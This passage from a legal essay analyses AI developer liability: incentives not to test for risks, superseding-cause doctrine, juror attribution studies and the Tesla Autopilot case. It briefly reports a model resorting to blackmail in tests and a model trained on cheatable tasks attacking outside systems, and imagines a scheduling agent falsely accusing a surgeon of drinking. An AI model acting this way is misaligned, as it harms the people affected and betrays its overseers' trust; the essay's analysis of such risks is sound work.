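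Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing for AI because society relies so heavily on developers to discover risks that nobody yet understands well. Makers of cars and chemicals also answer to regulators who can demand tests, but AI developers have faced much less of this oversight.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) as a case in which a company's internal records of a risk counted against it. Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. Ford could have fixed this for a few dollars per car, but sold the Pinto anyway. A California jury awarded a badly burned boy $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Ford was at fault for ignoring the tests, not for running them, but some company lawyers have drawn a different lesson. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based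 AI Policy* quotes a guide to writing corporate documents that "minimize litigation risks". One of the guide's examples is an engineer who emails his supervisor about a design problem.

Defence lawyers expect the same in AI cases. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, describe how claimants obtain test data, design discussions and early drafts of safety language before trial, then tell the jury a simple story that begins "They knew".

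Some made-up figures show when it pays not to look. Take the earlier estimates for 2026: a 20% chance (q) that the scheduler has a wrong goal, a one-in-twenty chance (d) that such a fault kills someone before anyone notices, and $10 million (L) for a death. The trial costs $50,000 (B). Suppose it always finds the fault, and that a repair costing $100,000 (F) always cures it. If s is the chance that a dead patient's family would actually recover the money, the developer saves by skipping the trial when

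$$q \times d \times s \times L < B + q \times F$$

The left side is $100,000 × s and the right side is $70,000, so the developer is better off without the trial if s is below 70%, even though the trial is worth its cost to society.

If nobody knows how to fix the fault, the repair cost F becomes the value of the whole product, because a developer that knew about the fault would risk punitive damages by releasing the scheduler. Developers are therefore most tempted not to look for the faults that are hardest to fix.

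### Chemicals that nobody tested

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, described the same incentive among chemical manufacturers. More than 80% of the chemicals on the market had no toxicity research available. A person with cancer had to produce scientific evidence that a particular chemical could cause it, and usually only the manufacturer could do that research. A manufacturer that did none therefore had what Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

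A manufacturer that did the research gained little from it. In some states, a company whose testing was state of the art was not liable for dangers that science discovered later. But if a court found the testing slightly inadequate, the company lost this protection and the claimant could use any bad results against it. Wagner accepts that science can't answer some questions about toxicity, but objects to making injured people bear the consequences when a reasonable amount of research would have answered the question. Wagner (2004) later added that when the stakes are high, companies also spend money to discredit public research that suggests their activities are harmful.

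The comparison with AI is limited because Wagner's argument concerns diseases that appear decades after exposure. Wagner notes that it may not hold for injuries that appear at once, because their cause is usually much easier to prove. The death at the hospital is one of these injuries. The hospital's records show when the man arrived and where the agent ranked him, so his family can connect the ranking to his death without the developer's tests. It would be much harder to prove that a chatbot contributed to a suicide, or that a hacker needed one particular model to carry out an attack, so developers of general-purpose models have more to gain from ignorance than the scheduler's developer does.

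### The people best placed to foresee the harm

Rane applies this to AI with the "foreseeability paradox." Given time and resources, developers could find out how their systems will go wrong, but they have the least incentive to do so.

Rane overstates the case by writing that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no tests of how their models could go wrong. Anthropic disclosed the blackmail in a system card, and OpenAI publishes safety scorecards. But each developer still decides which tests to run and how much to say about them.

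### Reasons to test anyway

A record of testing can also help a developer defend itself in court. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the company had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and pointed to its published scorecard. A developer with no tests could not have given that answer. In the cases Ramakrishnan found, the developers all said that they had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that its model's dangerously misaligned behaviour had been impossible to predict or prevent.

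This gives a company's lawyers an argument for testing. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* advises AI companies to record their results as a crucial defence, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial incentive to look for risks before release.

Ignorance is also a poor defence when a reasonable developer would have run the test, as it was for the manufacturers in *Borel*. Mukherjee and Chang add that a developer with safety logs and risk assessments has a duty to act on them.

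A developer that never ran the trial might still argue that nobody can say whether the trial would have revealed the fault. Gabriel Weil thinks this problem of proof will make it hard to hold AI developers liable in negligence. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof they require. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it.

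Deliberately avoiding looking for the risk can increase a developer's liability. Suppose an engineer had proposed the trial on walk-in patients and a manager had cancelled it by email because the results might come out in court. The email would probably hurt the developer's case more than the results would have, since a jury could see it as reckless indifference and award punitive damages. But the developer faces that risk only if someone raised the question and left a record of it.

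These counterweights are strong for familiar tests but weak for new ones. By 2026, a developer that skipped the trial at the new hospital would look careless. But nobody could have successfully sued Anthropic for failing to invent the scenarios in which Claude turned to blackmail, because no reasonable developer was yet expected to think of them. Running them gave Anthropic knowledge that a court could hold against it. Liability therefore does least to encourage the exploratory research that uncovers risks nobody has thought of.

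### Why strict liability would help only in part

Under strict liability, a developer is liable whether or not it was careless, so knowing about a risk might seem to do it no legal harm. The economist Steven Shavell argued that strict liability leads companies to obtain the right amount of information. Wagner thinks Shavell's argument wrongly assumes that claimants can get the evidence from someone other than the company.

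Ramakrishnan argues that the cure is partial at most, for two reasons. First, evidence that the developer knew about the danger would still expose it to punitive damages and to larger awards for pain and suffering. Second, legislatures could abolish both, but compensation alone is often too small to make companies careful.

The other reason is that claimants must still prove causation, and the developer has more to lose from evidence of causation when that evidence leads directly to liability. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer is deciding whether to let anyone download its model or to offer it only through its own servers, which can log what users do. Downloading is riskier, but if a hacker uses a downloaded copy, the victims may never be able to prove which model the hacker used. This gives the developer a reason to choose the riskier release under both negligence and strict liability.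 Under negligence, it must also worry that a jury will find the choice careless, but strict liability removes that worry.

In the formula above, strict liability raises s wherever causation is easy to prove. If the family's chance of recovery rose from 30% to 80%, running the trial would be cheaper for the scheduler's developer. For the downloaded model, s might stay low under either rule.

### Whether developers have become more secretive

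There is some evidence from cybersecurity that fear of litigation affects what companies write down. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. It found that lawyers often organise the response to a hack so that legal privilege, which keeps certain communications and documents out of court, covers as much as possible. According to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, some lawyers said they explicitly tried to prevent reports that showed glaring weaknesses.

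When lawyers discourage record-keeping after a cyberattack, this also hurts companies that were never hacked. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain that insurers often don't know which safeguards were in place when an attack succeeded, partly because lawyers didn't want anyone to record them, so insurers can't tell which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff think greater liability for AI could have a similar result.

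There is very little evidence about AI developers themselves. Ramakrishnan reasons from incentives and doesn't measure the effect, and nobody seems to have compared what developers published before and after the first lawsuits. The few visible signs point towards more disclosure. Anthropic published an account of its models' break-ins in 2026. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) cites a September 2026 news report in which OpenAI said it was "working on a framework" for more disclosure. It also cites one of the misalignment reports that OpenAI now posts on its website. But OpenAI made that statement about a framework while confirming an incident, so it may have been reacting to publicity. Outsiders also can't count the tests a company decided not to run.

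Developers also have competitive reasons to withhold warnings and limit testing, and these would remain even if developers were completely protected from lawsuits. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, builds a mathematical model in which a laboratory's warning about a dangerous capability also reveals to a competitor how far its research has progressed. In the model, the most advanced laboratories lose the most from this, so they withhold warnings more often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals.

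### Proposed remedies

Wagner would shift the burden of proof to manufacturers that hadn't published some minimal safety research, perhaps one or two short laboratory studies. Courts would presume that such a manufacturer's product caused the claimant's illness unless the manufacturer disproved it. A manufacturer that had done comprehensive testing, published the results and found little risk would be immune from liability, even if later research showed that the product was harmful. This depends on a clear list of tests, which Wagner would ideally have a scientific panel draw up. The list for schedulers could include a trial at each new kind of hospital. But any fixed list for a general-purpose model would soon be out of date, and developers might train their models to pass the tests.

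Rane proposes broader presumptions that AI behaves less predictably than people do and that it should not make decisions that could seriously harm someone. A developer could rebut them by publishing detailed tests of its system's behaviour, having outsiders test it, and letting independent experts check the data and code, confidentially if necessary. The developer would also need a new review whenever someone used the system for a different purpose. Developers could then reduce their liability by publishing. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) similarly proposes that a developer that keeps its methods closed should have to prove that its model didn't cause a reported harm.

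Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer that loses a case pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable for failing to hire such evaluators. But these penalties apply only once a claimant has won, so they would do little to deter a developer that expects its ignorance to defeat the claim. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks beforehand.

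Compulsory testing deals most directly with the incentive not to look for the risk, because the developer can no longer avoid creating a record. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* favours compulsory documentation for the same reason. Someone still has to check that the tests are serious. Ramakrishnan warns that former employees of the leading developers founded and largely staff many of the independent evaluators, that some probably still have a financial interest in those companies, and that the evaluators depend on the developers' goodwill for access. A legal right of access would at least end that dependence.

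The opposite approach is to reward disclosure with protection from lawsuits. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure the "carrot". Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported some protection so that risks are disclosed early. Rane would consider such protection only in extraordinary or low-risk cases, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns against blanket immunity for companies that obtain a certificate.

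A narrower rule would limit the use of a developer's disclosure as evidence against it, but the developer could still be liable for its conduct. American courts already have a similar rule for repairs, under which a claimant generally can't use a company's repairs after an accident to prove that it had been careless. A legislature could likewise stop the man's family from using a published trial to prove that the developer knew of the fault. But if the developer had found the fault, published it where no hospital would look and released the scheduler anyway, the rule would take away the family's best evidence. The protection should therefore apply only if the developer told the hospital and acted on the result.

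Confidential reporting might make competitors less likely to speed up in response to a warning. In Ding's model, paying laboratories to report produces more public warnings but makes each one more likely to speed up a rival. Adding a confidential channel can greatly reduce that reaction. The scheduler's developer would still have to warn the hospital, because its doctors would not learn from a confidential report to a regulator that they should check the walk-in patients.

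## Whether an AI system's own choice can end its developer's liability

If the man's family obtains the developer's documents and the jury finds that releasing the scheduler without a trial on walk-in patients was careless, the developer can still make its second argument, that the agent's own ranking was a superseding cause. California has barred this defence by statute, but courts elsewhere would have to apply rules that judges made for people, animals and the weather.

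### When a later event excuses the defendant

For decades, American courts took guidance from section 442 of the 1965 *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which lists six considerations for a court to weigh together.

| Consideration in section 442 | The scheduler's ranking |
|---|---|
| Did the later event bring a different kind of harm from the one the carelessness would otherwise have caused? | No. A sick man waited too long, which is what a bad scheduler threatens. |
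| Does the event look extraordinary in hindsight? | Arguably, if the court looks at the reason for the ranking. |
| Did it operate independently of the situation the defendant created? | No. The developer's training produced the preference for ambulances. |
| Did it come from a third person's act or failure to act? | No. The agent is not a person in law. |
| Was that act wrongful, so that the third person is liable for it? | Nobody can sue the agent. |
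| How blameworthy was the third person? | There is no third person to blame. |

The last three considerations often help defendants, because courts more readily excuse a careless person when someone more culpable acted afterwards. But they apply only when a third person has acted, and the developer can't point to one. That leaves the second consideration, whether the result looks extraordinary. Putting a dying man behind patients who could have waited would look extraordinary to a doctor, but less so to an engineer who knows that trained systems rely on whatever accompanied success in training.

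Section 449 adds a rule that is worse for the developer. If the likelihood that a third person will do a certain thing is one of the reasons the defendant's conduct was careless, the defendant stays liable when that person does it, even if the act is a crime. English judges reason the same way. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked when he went out, and a thief stole her jewellery. The decorator had to pay because theft was the risk that made it careless to leave the door unlocked.

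The *Restatement (Third)* drops the list, and its section 34 applies the risk standard from the trampoline case to any harm that a natural force or someone's independent act also helped to cause. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) quotes the drafters' reason, which is that it would be inconsistent to find people negligent for failing to guard against someone else's misconduct and then excuse them because the misconduct happened.

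Courts took a long time to adopt foreseeability as the test for both careless and deliberate intervening acts. In a 1910 Kentucky case that Kowert describes, a railway company's tank car derailed and spilled gasoline into a street, where it exploded. The court thought the company would be liable if a man had ignited the gasoline carelessly while lighting a cigar, but not if he had done it on purpose. Most courts would now ask only whether someone like him was foreseeable in either case. In *Derdiarian v. Felix* (1980), a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a badly protected roadworks site, where boiling liquid set a worker on fire. New York's highest court let a jury decide whether the accident was foreseeable and did not require the contractor to have anticipated exactly how it would happen.

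Kowert connects this to a broader change. Under an older approach, the plaintiff's injury alone had to be likely and serious enough to make the conduct careless. Many courts now consider the whole range of dangers the conduct created, so more intervening events count as foreseeable. Some judges still give extra weight to crimes and treat borderline ones as unforeseeable.

### Free, informed and deliberate acts

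*Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, gives a well-known defence of the Kentucky court's distinction between the cigar and the deliberate match. It argues that judges who talk about causes mostly follow ordinary usage. When people trace a disaster back through its causes, they usually stop at a free, informed and deliberate human act intended to bring it about.

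In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken and starts a fire. If a breeze spreads the flames to a forest, the man has caused the forest to burn down. If the flames are about to die out when a stranger pours petrol on them, the stranger has caused it instead. The forest would have survived without the breeze in the first case and without the stranger in the second, so necessity doesn't explain the difference. Hart and Honoré also treat an extraordinary coincidence as breaking the causal chain, as when a tree falls on someone whom an attacker has just knocked down.

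A person's act must be free, informed and deliberate to break the chain of causation. Someone who acts under threat is not free, someone who mistakes petrol for water is not informed, and someone who knocks over a petrol can by accident does not act deliberately.

The scheduler's choice fits this test poorly. The man's readings were in its input, but nothing suggests that it connected them with his death. If it aimed at anything, it aimed at putting ambulance arrivals first, and his death was a side effect. That preference came from the developer's training, so it is hard to call the choice "free".

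More capable agents come closer to making a choice that could end the developer's liability. The model that Qi and colleagues trained on tasks it could cheat at sometimes attacked outside systems that it had described as real. A court might call these attacks informed and deliberate, but it would have more trouble calling them free, since the researchers had selected the tasks that taught the model to behave this way.

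Hart and Honoré were describing how people talk about other people. When the stranger with the petrol breaks the causal chain, the owner of the forest can sue the stranger. Their account doesn't cover cases where the supposed chooser has no money and can't be sued. Even for human choosers, it needs exceptions for cases like the decorator's, where the thief acted freely but the decorator was still liable.

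### Animals, children and the weather

Judges have long dealt with things that act but can't be held liable themselves. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge whom Kowert quotes, wrote that a zoo that lets out a tiger can't escape liability by arguing that the tiger was the superseding cause of the mauling. The burning rat in *Daniels* likewise didn't relieve the employer of liability.

In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a driver left a horse-drawn van unattended in a busy London street, and a boy threw a stone at the horses. They bolted, and a policeman was hurt stopping them. The van's owners blamed the boy but lost, because the risk of a mischievous boy frightening the horses is why a driver shouldn't leave them unattended in a crowded street.

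The rules on animals could also help a developer. At common law, the keeper of a tiger is strictly liable, but the owner of a dog traditionally was not unless he knew that this particular dog was dangerous. A developer could fairly compare a well-tested scheduler to a dog that has never bitten anyone. The comparison supports an argument about what the developer knew, but not one about the system's own choice, because no court would excuse a dog's owner on the ground that the dog chose to bite.

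A young child's act rarely breaks the chain of causation, even when it is deliberate. The father with the loaded gun would be liable if his child aimed it and fired. Kowert cites a 1977 Michigan decision about a company that marketed slingshots to children. The marketing was careless because children have poor judgement, and the court counted a child's careless shot at a bystander among the foreseeable risks.

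Courts, however, treat a seventeen-year-old's decisions very differently from a four-year-old's, and a developer might argue that its most capable systems are comparable to grown children. But a grown child is no longer under his parents' control and is liable for his own wrongs, whereas a developer can often still update or withdraw its system, and the system itself bears no liability.

Ordinary wind and rain don't end a careless person's liability, but an extraordinary storm can. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, it does so only if it causes a different kind of harm from the one whose risk made the conduct careless.

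### Systems that go on learning after the sale

The idea that an AI system could supersede its developer's carelessness usually goes back to a 2016 article by Matthew Scherer. As Kowert quotes it, the conduct of a learning system "could be viewed as a superseding cause" of the harm it does. A learning system changes with its experiences, and the developer doesn't control the ones it has after the sale, so those experiences may be an unforeseeable cause of what the system does next. Scherer worried that this result would leave victims without compensation, and he didn't recommend it.

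Kowert compares newly sold software to a child's brain and gives the example of a robot butler that learns from its racist owner. When a black delivery driver comes to the door, the robot takes him for a burglar and attacks him. Kowert thinks the developer would probably fail to get the case dismissed. The developer could not have predicted this attack, but it could have foreseen that some owners would teach such a machine bad things, and *Derdiarian* does not require more precise foresight than that.

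All five of Kowert's hypotheticals involve a person who behaves badly or carelessly, so most of the reasoning is about human misuse. The butler comes closest to a machine acting on its own, but even there the owner taught it. Kowert's conclusion about a system that goes wrong on its own therefore extends the argument beyond these cases, although the point about precision easily applies there too.

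Goal misgeneralization fits Scherer's argument poorly, because the unintended goal usually forms during training. The hospital's scheduler already prioritized ambulance arrivals when it left the developer. If an engineer had entered the man's record and the other patients' records that day, it would have ranked him last. The scheduler was the same at the new hospital, and only the patients were different. Similarly, a car whose brakes fail in the first heavy rain after the sale does something new, but nobody would call the brake failure an intervening cause.

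Suppose instead that the scheduler ranks patients correctly when it is sold, but keeps adjusting itself to corrections from the hospital's staff. Ambulance crews complain loudly when their patients wait, while walk-in patients don't know whom to complain to. The staff correct only the mistakes they hear about, so after six months the scheduler favours patients who arrive by ambulance. The developer now has a much better argument, because the bias developed after the sale.

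The developer may still lose. Such drift is a reason to limit what a system can learn on site or to check its rankings every few weeks, and a developer that did neither was careless about the drift that occurred. Abungu would add that the developer chose a product that keeps learning. Updates can also change the order of events. If the developer released a new version in the fifth month without checking the rankings, its latest carelessness came after most of the learning.

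### Tool or agent

Both obvious ways of describing the scheduler to the court weaken the developer's defense. If the scheduler is a tool, it made no choice that could break the causal link between the developer and the death. If it is an agent, the risk that it would go wrong is the reason care was needed before its release.

Courts have tended to treat AI as a tool. Mishcon de Reya's *AI & liability* (2026) quotes a draft statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce that AI will in many cases "simply be considered a tool" of those who control it. In a Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, two trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market price, and the result depended partly on what one side had known. The trial judge compared such software to a kitchen blender and looked at what its programmer had known. The appeal court also looked to the programmer in 2020. But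 these programs followed fixed rules, and the trial judge left open how the law should treat a machine that could be said to have a mind of its own.

The tool half of the dilemma is open to an objection. A storm can be a superseding cause even though it isn't an agent, so the developer could stop arguing that the system made a choice and instead compare its behaviour to a storm. The third consideration in section 442 mostly answers this objection. A storm arises independently of the defendant, whereas the scheduler's preference came from the data, reward and network that the developer picked, and the developer sold the scheduler to the hospital.

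The argument that the AI system is an agent whose own choice ends the developer's liability conflicts with section 449 and the tiger example. Taken literally, section 449 covers only acts of a "third person", which an AI system is not. This doesn't help the developer, because the considerations in section 442 that might have excused it also require a third person. If a court reads "third person" broadly enough to include the AI system under section 442, it has every reason to do the same under section 449.

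Treating an AI system as a person would also expose its developer to vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work even if the employers weren't careless themselves. Mishcon de Reya and Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, both explain that English law can't apply this rule to an AI system because the system isn't a legal person. A developer that relies on the system's choice is therefore asking the court to treat the system as a person only when that excuses the company.

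*Legal Causation and AI* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, raises the practical objection that if an AI system could be an intervening agent, companies could avoid liability by using one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the scheduler has a 1% chance of causing a death valued at $10 million, an expected loss of $100,000. For $30,000, the developer could halve the risk by adding a fixed rule that stops the agent from putting anyone with dangerous readings near the bottom of the list. A developer that must pay for deaths adds the rule, because $30,000 for the rule plus the remaining expected loss of $50,000 is less than $100,000. If the system's full autonomy gave the developer a complete defence, the developer would leave the rule out and expect to pay nothing.

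### Cases that might escape the dilemma

The agent half of the dilemma assumes that the harm matches the risk that made the release careless, but the two can differ. Suppose the developer's only carelessness was skipping the trial on walk-in patients. The scheduler also has an email account for sending appointment letters. One surgeon keeps cancelling operations and leaving slots empty, so the scheduler writes to the hospital's board, falsely accusing him of drinking, and he loses his job. A trial on walk-in patients would not have made this less likely, so the surgeon can't rely on the developer's failure to run one.

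The developer is not liable on that claim, but the agent's choice has little to do with it. The same rule would protect the developer if the waiting-room ceiling had fallen on a patient, an accident that involves no choice. The surgeon could better argue that the developer was careless to give a scheduling agent an unsupervised email account. A jury might agree if the developer released the agent after Anthropic's 2025 disclosure that a model had tried blackmail in tests, but the argument would be weak for a release in 2020.

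A Massachusetts case is harder to reconcile with the dilemma. In *Kent v. Commonwealth* (2002), which Kowert summarises, a parole board released a man serving a life sentence for murder, and he later shot a police officer. Violence is surely the main risk of releasing a murderer, yet the court held that the shooting was too unforeseeable for the state to be liable. So courts don't always hold releasers responsible when the harm they risked occurs. But a developer can't rely on *Kent* for its scheduler, because the scheduler, unlike the man who shot the officer, is not an adult whom the state can put on trial.

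The law could change this by giving AI systems some form of legal personality. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the official law reform body for England and Wales, ends by considering that option. The Commission calls it potentially radical and doubts that current systems are advanced enough to justify it. If an AI system could be sued and had insurance or assets to pay damages, the injured person would have another defendant to claim against, and it would be less absurd to treat the system's acts as breaking the chain of causation.

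A developer might also use the defence to reduce its liability rather than end it. In most American states a jury can divide fault by percentage among those responsible, and Kowert expects intervening causes to reduce a developer's share more often than they eliminate it. This works reasonably well when the other cause is a careless hospital, which can pay its share. But if a jury gave 60% of the fault to the agent itself, the family could lose 60% of its compensation in a state where each defendant pays only its own share. Rules on dividing fault generally refer to persons or parties, so a judge should refuse to let the jury assign any to the agent. The developer would do better to argue that its own carelessness was slight.

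### Autonomy in English law

The Law Commission's paper also describes how the defence could leave victims with nobody to sue. AI systems can't be defendants, and a developer might argue that an unpredicted output was an intervening cause or was not reasonably foreseeable. If everyone involved escapes liability this way, the result is what the Commission calls a "liability gap".

Its example is a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The makers designed it to recognise people and avoid harming them, tested it thoroughly and never saw it hurt anyone. Nobody knows why it happened. The robot may have mistaken the child for rubbish, which would be a failure of competence, or it may have worked out that the house would stay cleaner if the child couldn't make a mess, which looks more like a wrong goal.

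The Commission thinks the difference probably doesn't matter to foreseeability. A machine that moves around in the same rooms as an infant might hurt the infant somehow, and even a small chance of that is enough. The makers' better defence is that they took all reasonable care and so did not breach their duty. The Commission then asks whether this reasoning makes every harm from an autonomous system foreseeable, since with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected". It leaves the question open, but adds that a gap in liability is not automatically a fault in the law, because plenty of harm that people do to each other also goes uncompensated.

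HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reports that the Taskforce's January 2026 draft compared an AI system's learning to an act of God, a natural event so extreme that it can displace the defendant's wrongdoing as the effective cause. Learning new behaviour could in principle break the chain of causation between the developer and the output. The drafters expected courts to be slow to reach that conclusion, because there are policy reasons for holding someone liable.

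The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final legal statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026. The statement is not binding, but Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) notes that English courts have cited and followed the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptocurrency. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) and Pinsent Masons both quote its main conclusion on autonomy, which is that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that a system causes by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much will depend on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely someone supervised it or should have.

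According to Freshfields, the statement treats autonomous acts as closer in substance to human decisions. On Hart and Honoré's view, that ought to help the developer. Mandagere reports a comparison with children that counts against the developer. English courts usually don't let a child's limited autonomy break the chain of causation, even when the child acts deliberately and voluntarily. Freshfields also mentions the policy problem that there may be nobody else to hold responsible.

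The exception for unforeseeable acts has to be fairly narrow for the rule to have any effect. The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", and by autonomous it partly means that the relationship between input and output is unpredictable. If any unpredictable output were an unforeseeable act, the exception would cover every AI system and nobody would be liable. The words "of the kind" avoid this because only the kind of act has to be foreseeable, and misranking patients is a foreseeable kind of act even if the preference for ambulances was not foreseeable.

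The developer of a general-purpose model has more room to argue that the system's own choice ends the developer's liability. Mandagere notes that some output of a foundation model (a large general model that other companies build products on) will inevitably be unpredictable, and that a court might attribute some of it to a decision other than the developer's. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports a further concession that, at higher levels of autonomy and where several agents work together, courts may find it hard to impose liability on AI providers without developing the law of tort. This is in tension with the taskforce's view that autonomy makes liability more likely. Perhaps each is true in different cases. Giving a scheduler more freedom makes it more obvious that it needs watching, but when fifty agents from different companies produce a result together, it may be impossible to say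 which developer should have watched for what.

Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that somebody has decided to use the AI, and that in most real examples this decision, or a decision not to use it, causes the harm. He acknowledged that a reasonable decision to deploy a system can still lead to harm. In that case the man's family would lose because the developer had not been careless, whether or not the agent had made a choice.

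### How ordinary people assign causes

In England, a judge would normally decide these questions alone. In the United States, they usually go to a jury, and jurors bring their own ideas about causation. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested some of those ideas in five studies with participants from Britain and the United States. Participants read a short story about the hacking of bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

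In the first study, 50 people read that a user had told an AI system to make money and that the system had chosen to do it by hacking. They rated the system 80 and the user 42 for causing the loss, and 78 and 45 for blame. These ratings seem to help a defendant that wants to blame the AI system, although the defendant in this story was the user, not the developer.

The second study varied who had decided what, with a little over fifty people reading each version.

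| Who chose the goal and the method | AI system's causal rating | User's causal rating |
|---|---|---|
| User chose both | 62 | 82 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 80 | 51 |
| AI chose both | 78 | 48 |

People blamed the machine much more when it chose its own method. Their blame did not change significantly when it also chose its own goal, even though in that version it had started seeking power on its own initiative. If jurors think this way, a developer who has shown that the system chose its method gains nothing more by proving that it also chose its goal.

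Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. When an AI system told a person to make money and the person decided to hack banks, the person's causal rating rose above 90 and the system's fell below 30. An AI system in the person's role had been rated only 80. Participants seem to accept an AI system as the main cause of a loss but give its decision slightly less weight than a human's, which is roughly the view Hart and Honoré would take.

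The fourth study is the most useful here because it added the developer to the scenario. In one version, the user ordered the hacking. The developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other version, the user asked only for money and left the system unsupervised. The developer had skipped the security tests that could have revealed the problem. About 80 people read each version.

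Participants held the developer responsible in both cases. When it had skipped the tests, they rated it slightly above the AI system as a cause and thought it better able to foresee the loss, although neither difference was statistically significant. Adding the developer hardly changed the ratings of the AI system but lowered the user's, especially in the version where the user had only asked for money. Participants apparently saw no contradiction in saying that both the AI system and its developer caused the loss, but a superseding-cause defence depends on jurors seeing one.

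The developer's causal rating was also about the same in both versions, though the system had much more freedom in the second. But the developer's misconduct changed too, from ignoring test results to not running the tests. The effects of the two changes could have cancelled out, so the similar ratings don't show whether a system's autonomy protects its developer. Every developer described to participants was careless, so the study also doesn't show how people would treat a company that had tested properly.

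A fifth study described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the user had asked only for money, the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, even though nothing about the user had changed. A defence lawyer might therefore describe an AI system as having as many parts as possible, but Carro and Lagnado didn't test whether this would help a developer as it helped the user.

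These participants read a few paragraphs about a crime, online and alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence for days, receive instructions on the law and argue with one another before they decide. A scheduler that leaves a man waiting breaks no law and attacks nobody, so people may find it harder to blame. They would then presumably look for a person to blame at the developer or the hospital.

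## When a deployer, a user or an attacker also contributed

A person's act is much more likely to end the developer's liability than the scheduler's own ranking is. A hospital manager who ignores a warning can understand the danger and choose to run the risk, and the patient's family can sue the hospital. Most objections to blaming the AI system don't apply to a person who also did something wrong. But that person's wrongdoing usually only reduces what the developer pays.

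### When a person's act ends liability and when it divides the damages

Under the risk standard, a developer remains liable despite someone else's later wrong if the risk of that wrong was part of what made the developer's conduct careless. Ordinary carelessness by others usually meets this test, because a company should expect that some of its customers will look at their phones while driving or leave documents unread. Deliberate misuse and crime are more likely to end liability, though the decorator who left the door unlocked still had to pay for what a thief stole.

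Judges once had a stronger reason to look for a superseding cause, because a defendant who was only slightly at fault could have to pay for the whole loss. Calling someone else's act superseding spared that defendant. Most American states now use comparative fault, under which the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. A judge who thinks the hospital behaved much worse than the developer can let the jury account for that in the percentages.

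How much a developer owes for its share of the fault depends on the jurisdiction. Suppose the damages for a death are $10 million, the developer is 30% at fault, and a hacker who can't be found is 70% at fault. Where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer owes $3 million. Where liability is "joint and several", as it generally is in England, the family can collect all $10 million from the developer, which then has to find the hacker to recover the other $7 million. If the hacking was a superseding cause, the developer owes nothing under either rule.

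The injured person can be at fault too. The court then reduces the award by that person's percentage of the fault, and in many states a claimant who was more than half to blame gets nothing.

### The driver in *Benavides v. Tesla*

The clearest example of a jury dividing fault between a technology company and a careless user comes from a car crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on an unlit rural road using Autopilot, which steers the car within its lane and controls its speed. He dropped his phone, reached down for it, ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck a couple, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

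McGee had driven carelessly. Autopilot would have held the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but he was pressing the accelerator. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the intersection if he had looked up, and that he knew he was responsible for driving safely even with Autopilot on.

But Tesla had reason to expect this. In the three months McGee had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" against him for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot. The owner's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere. The car also detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the SUV but did not brake or sound an alarm about them. The two sides disputed whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the automatic braking.

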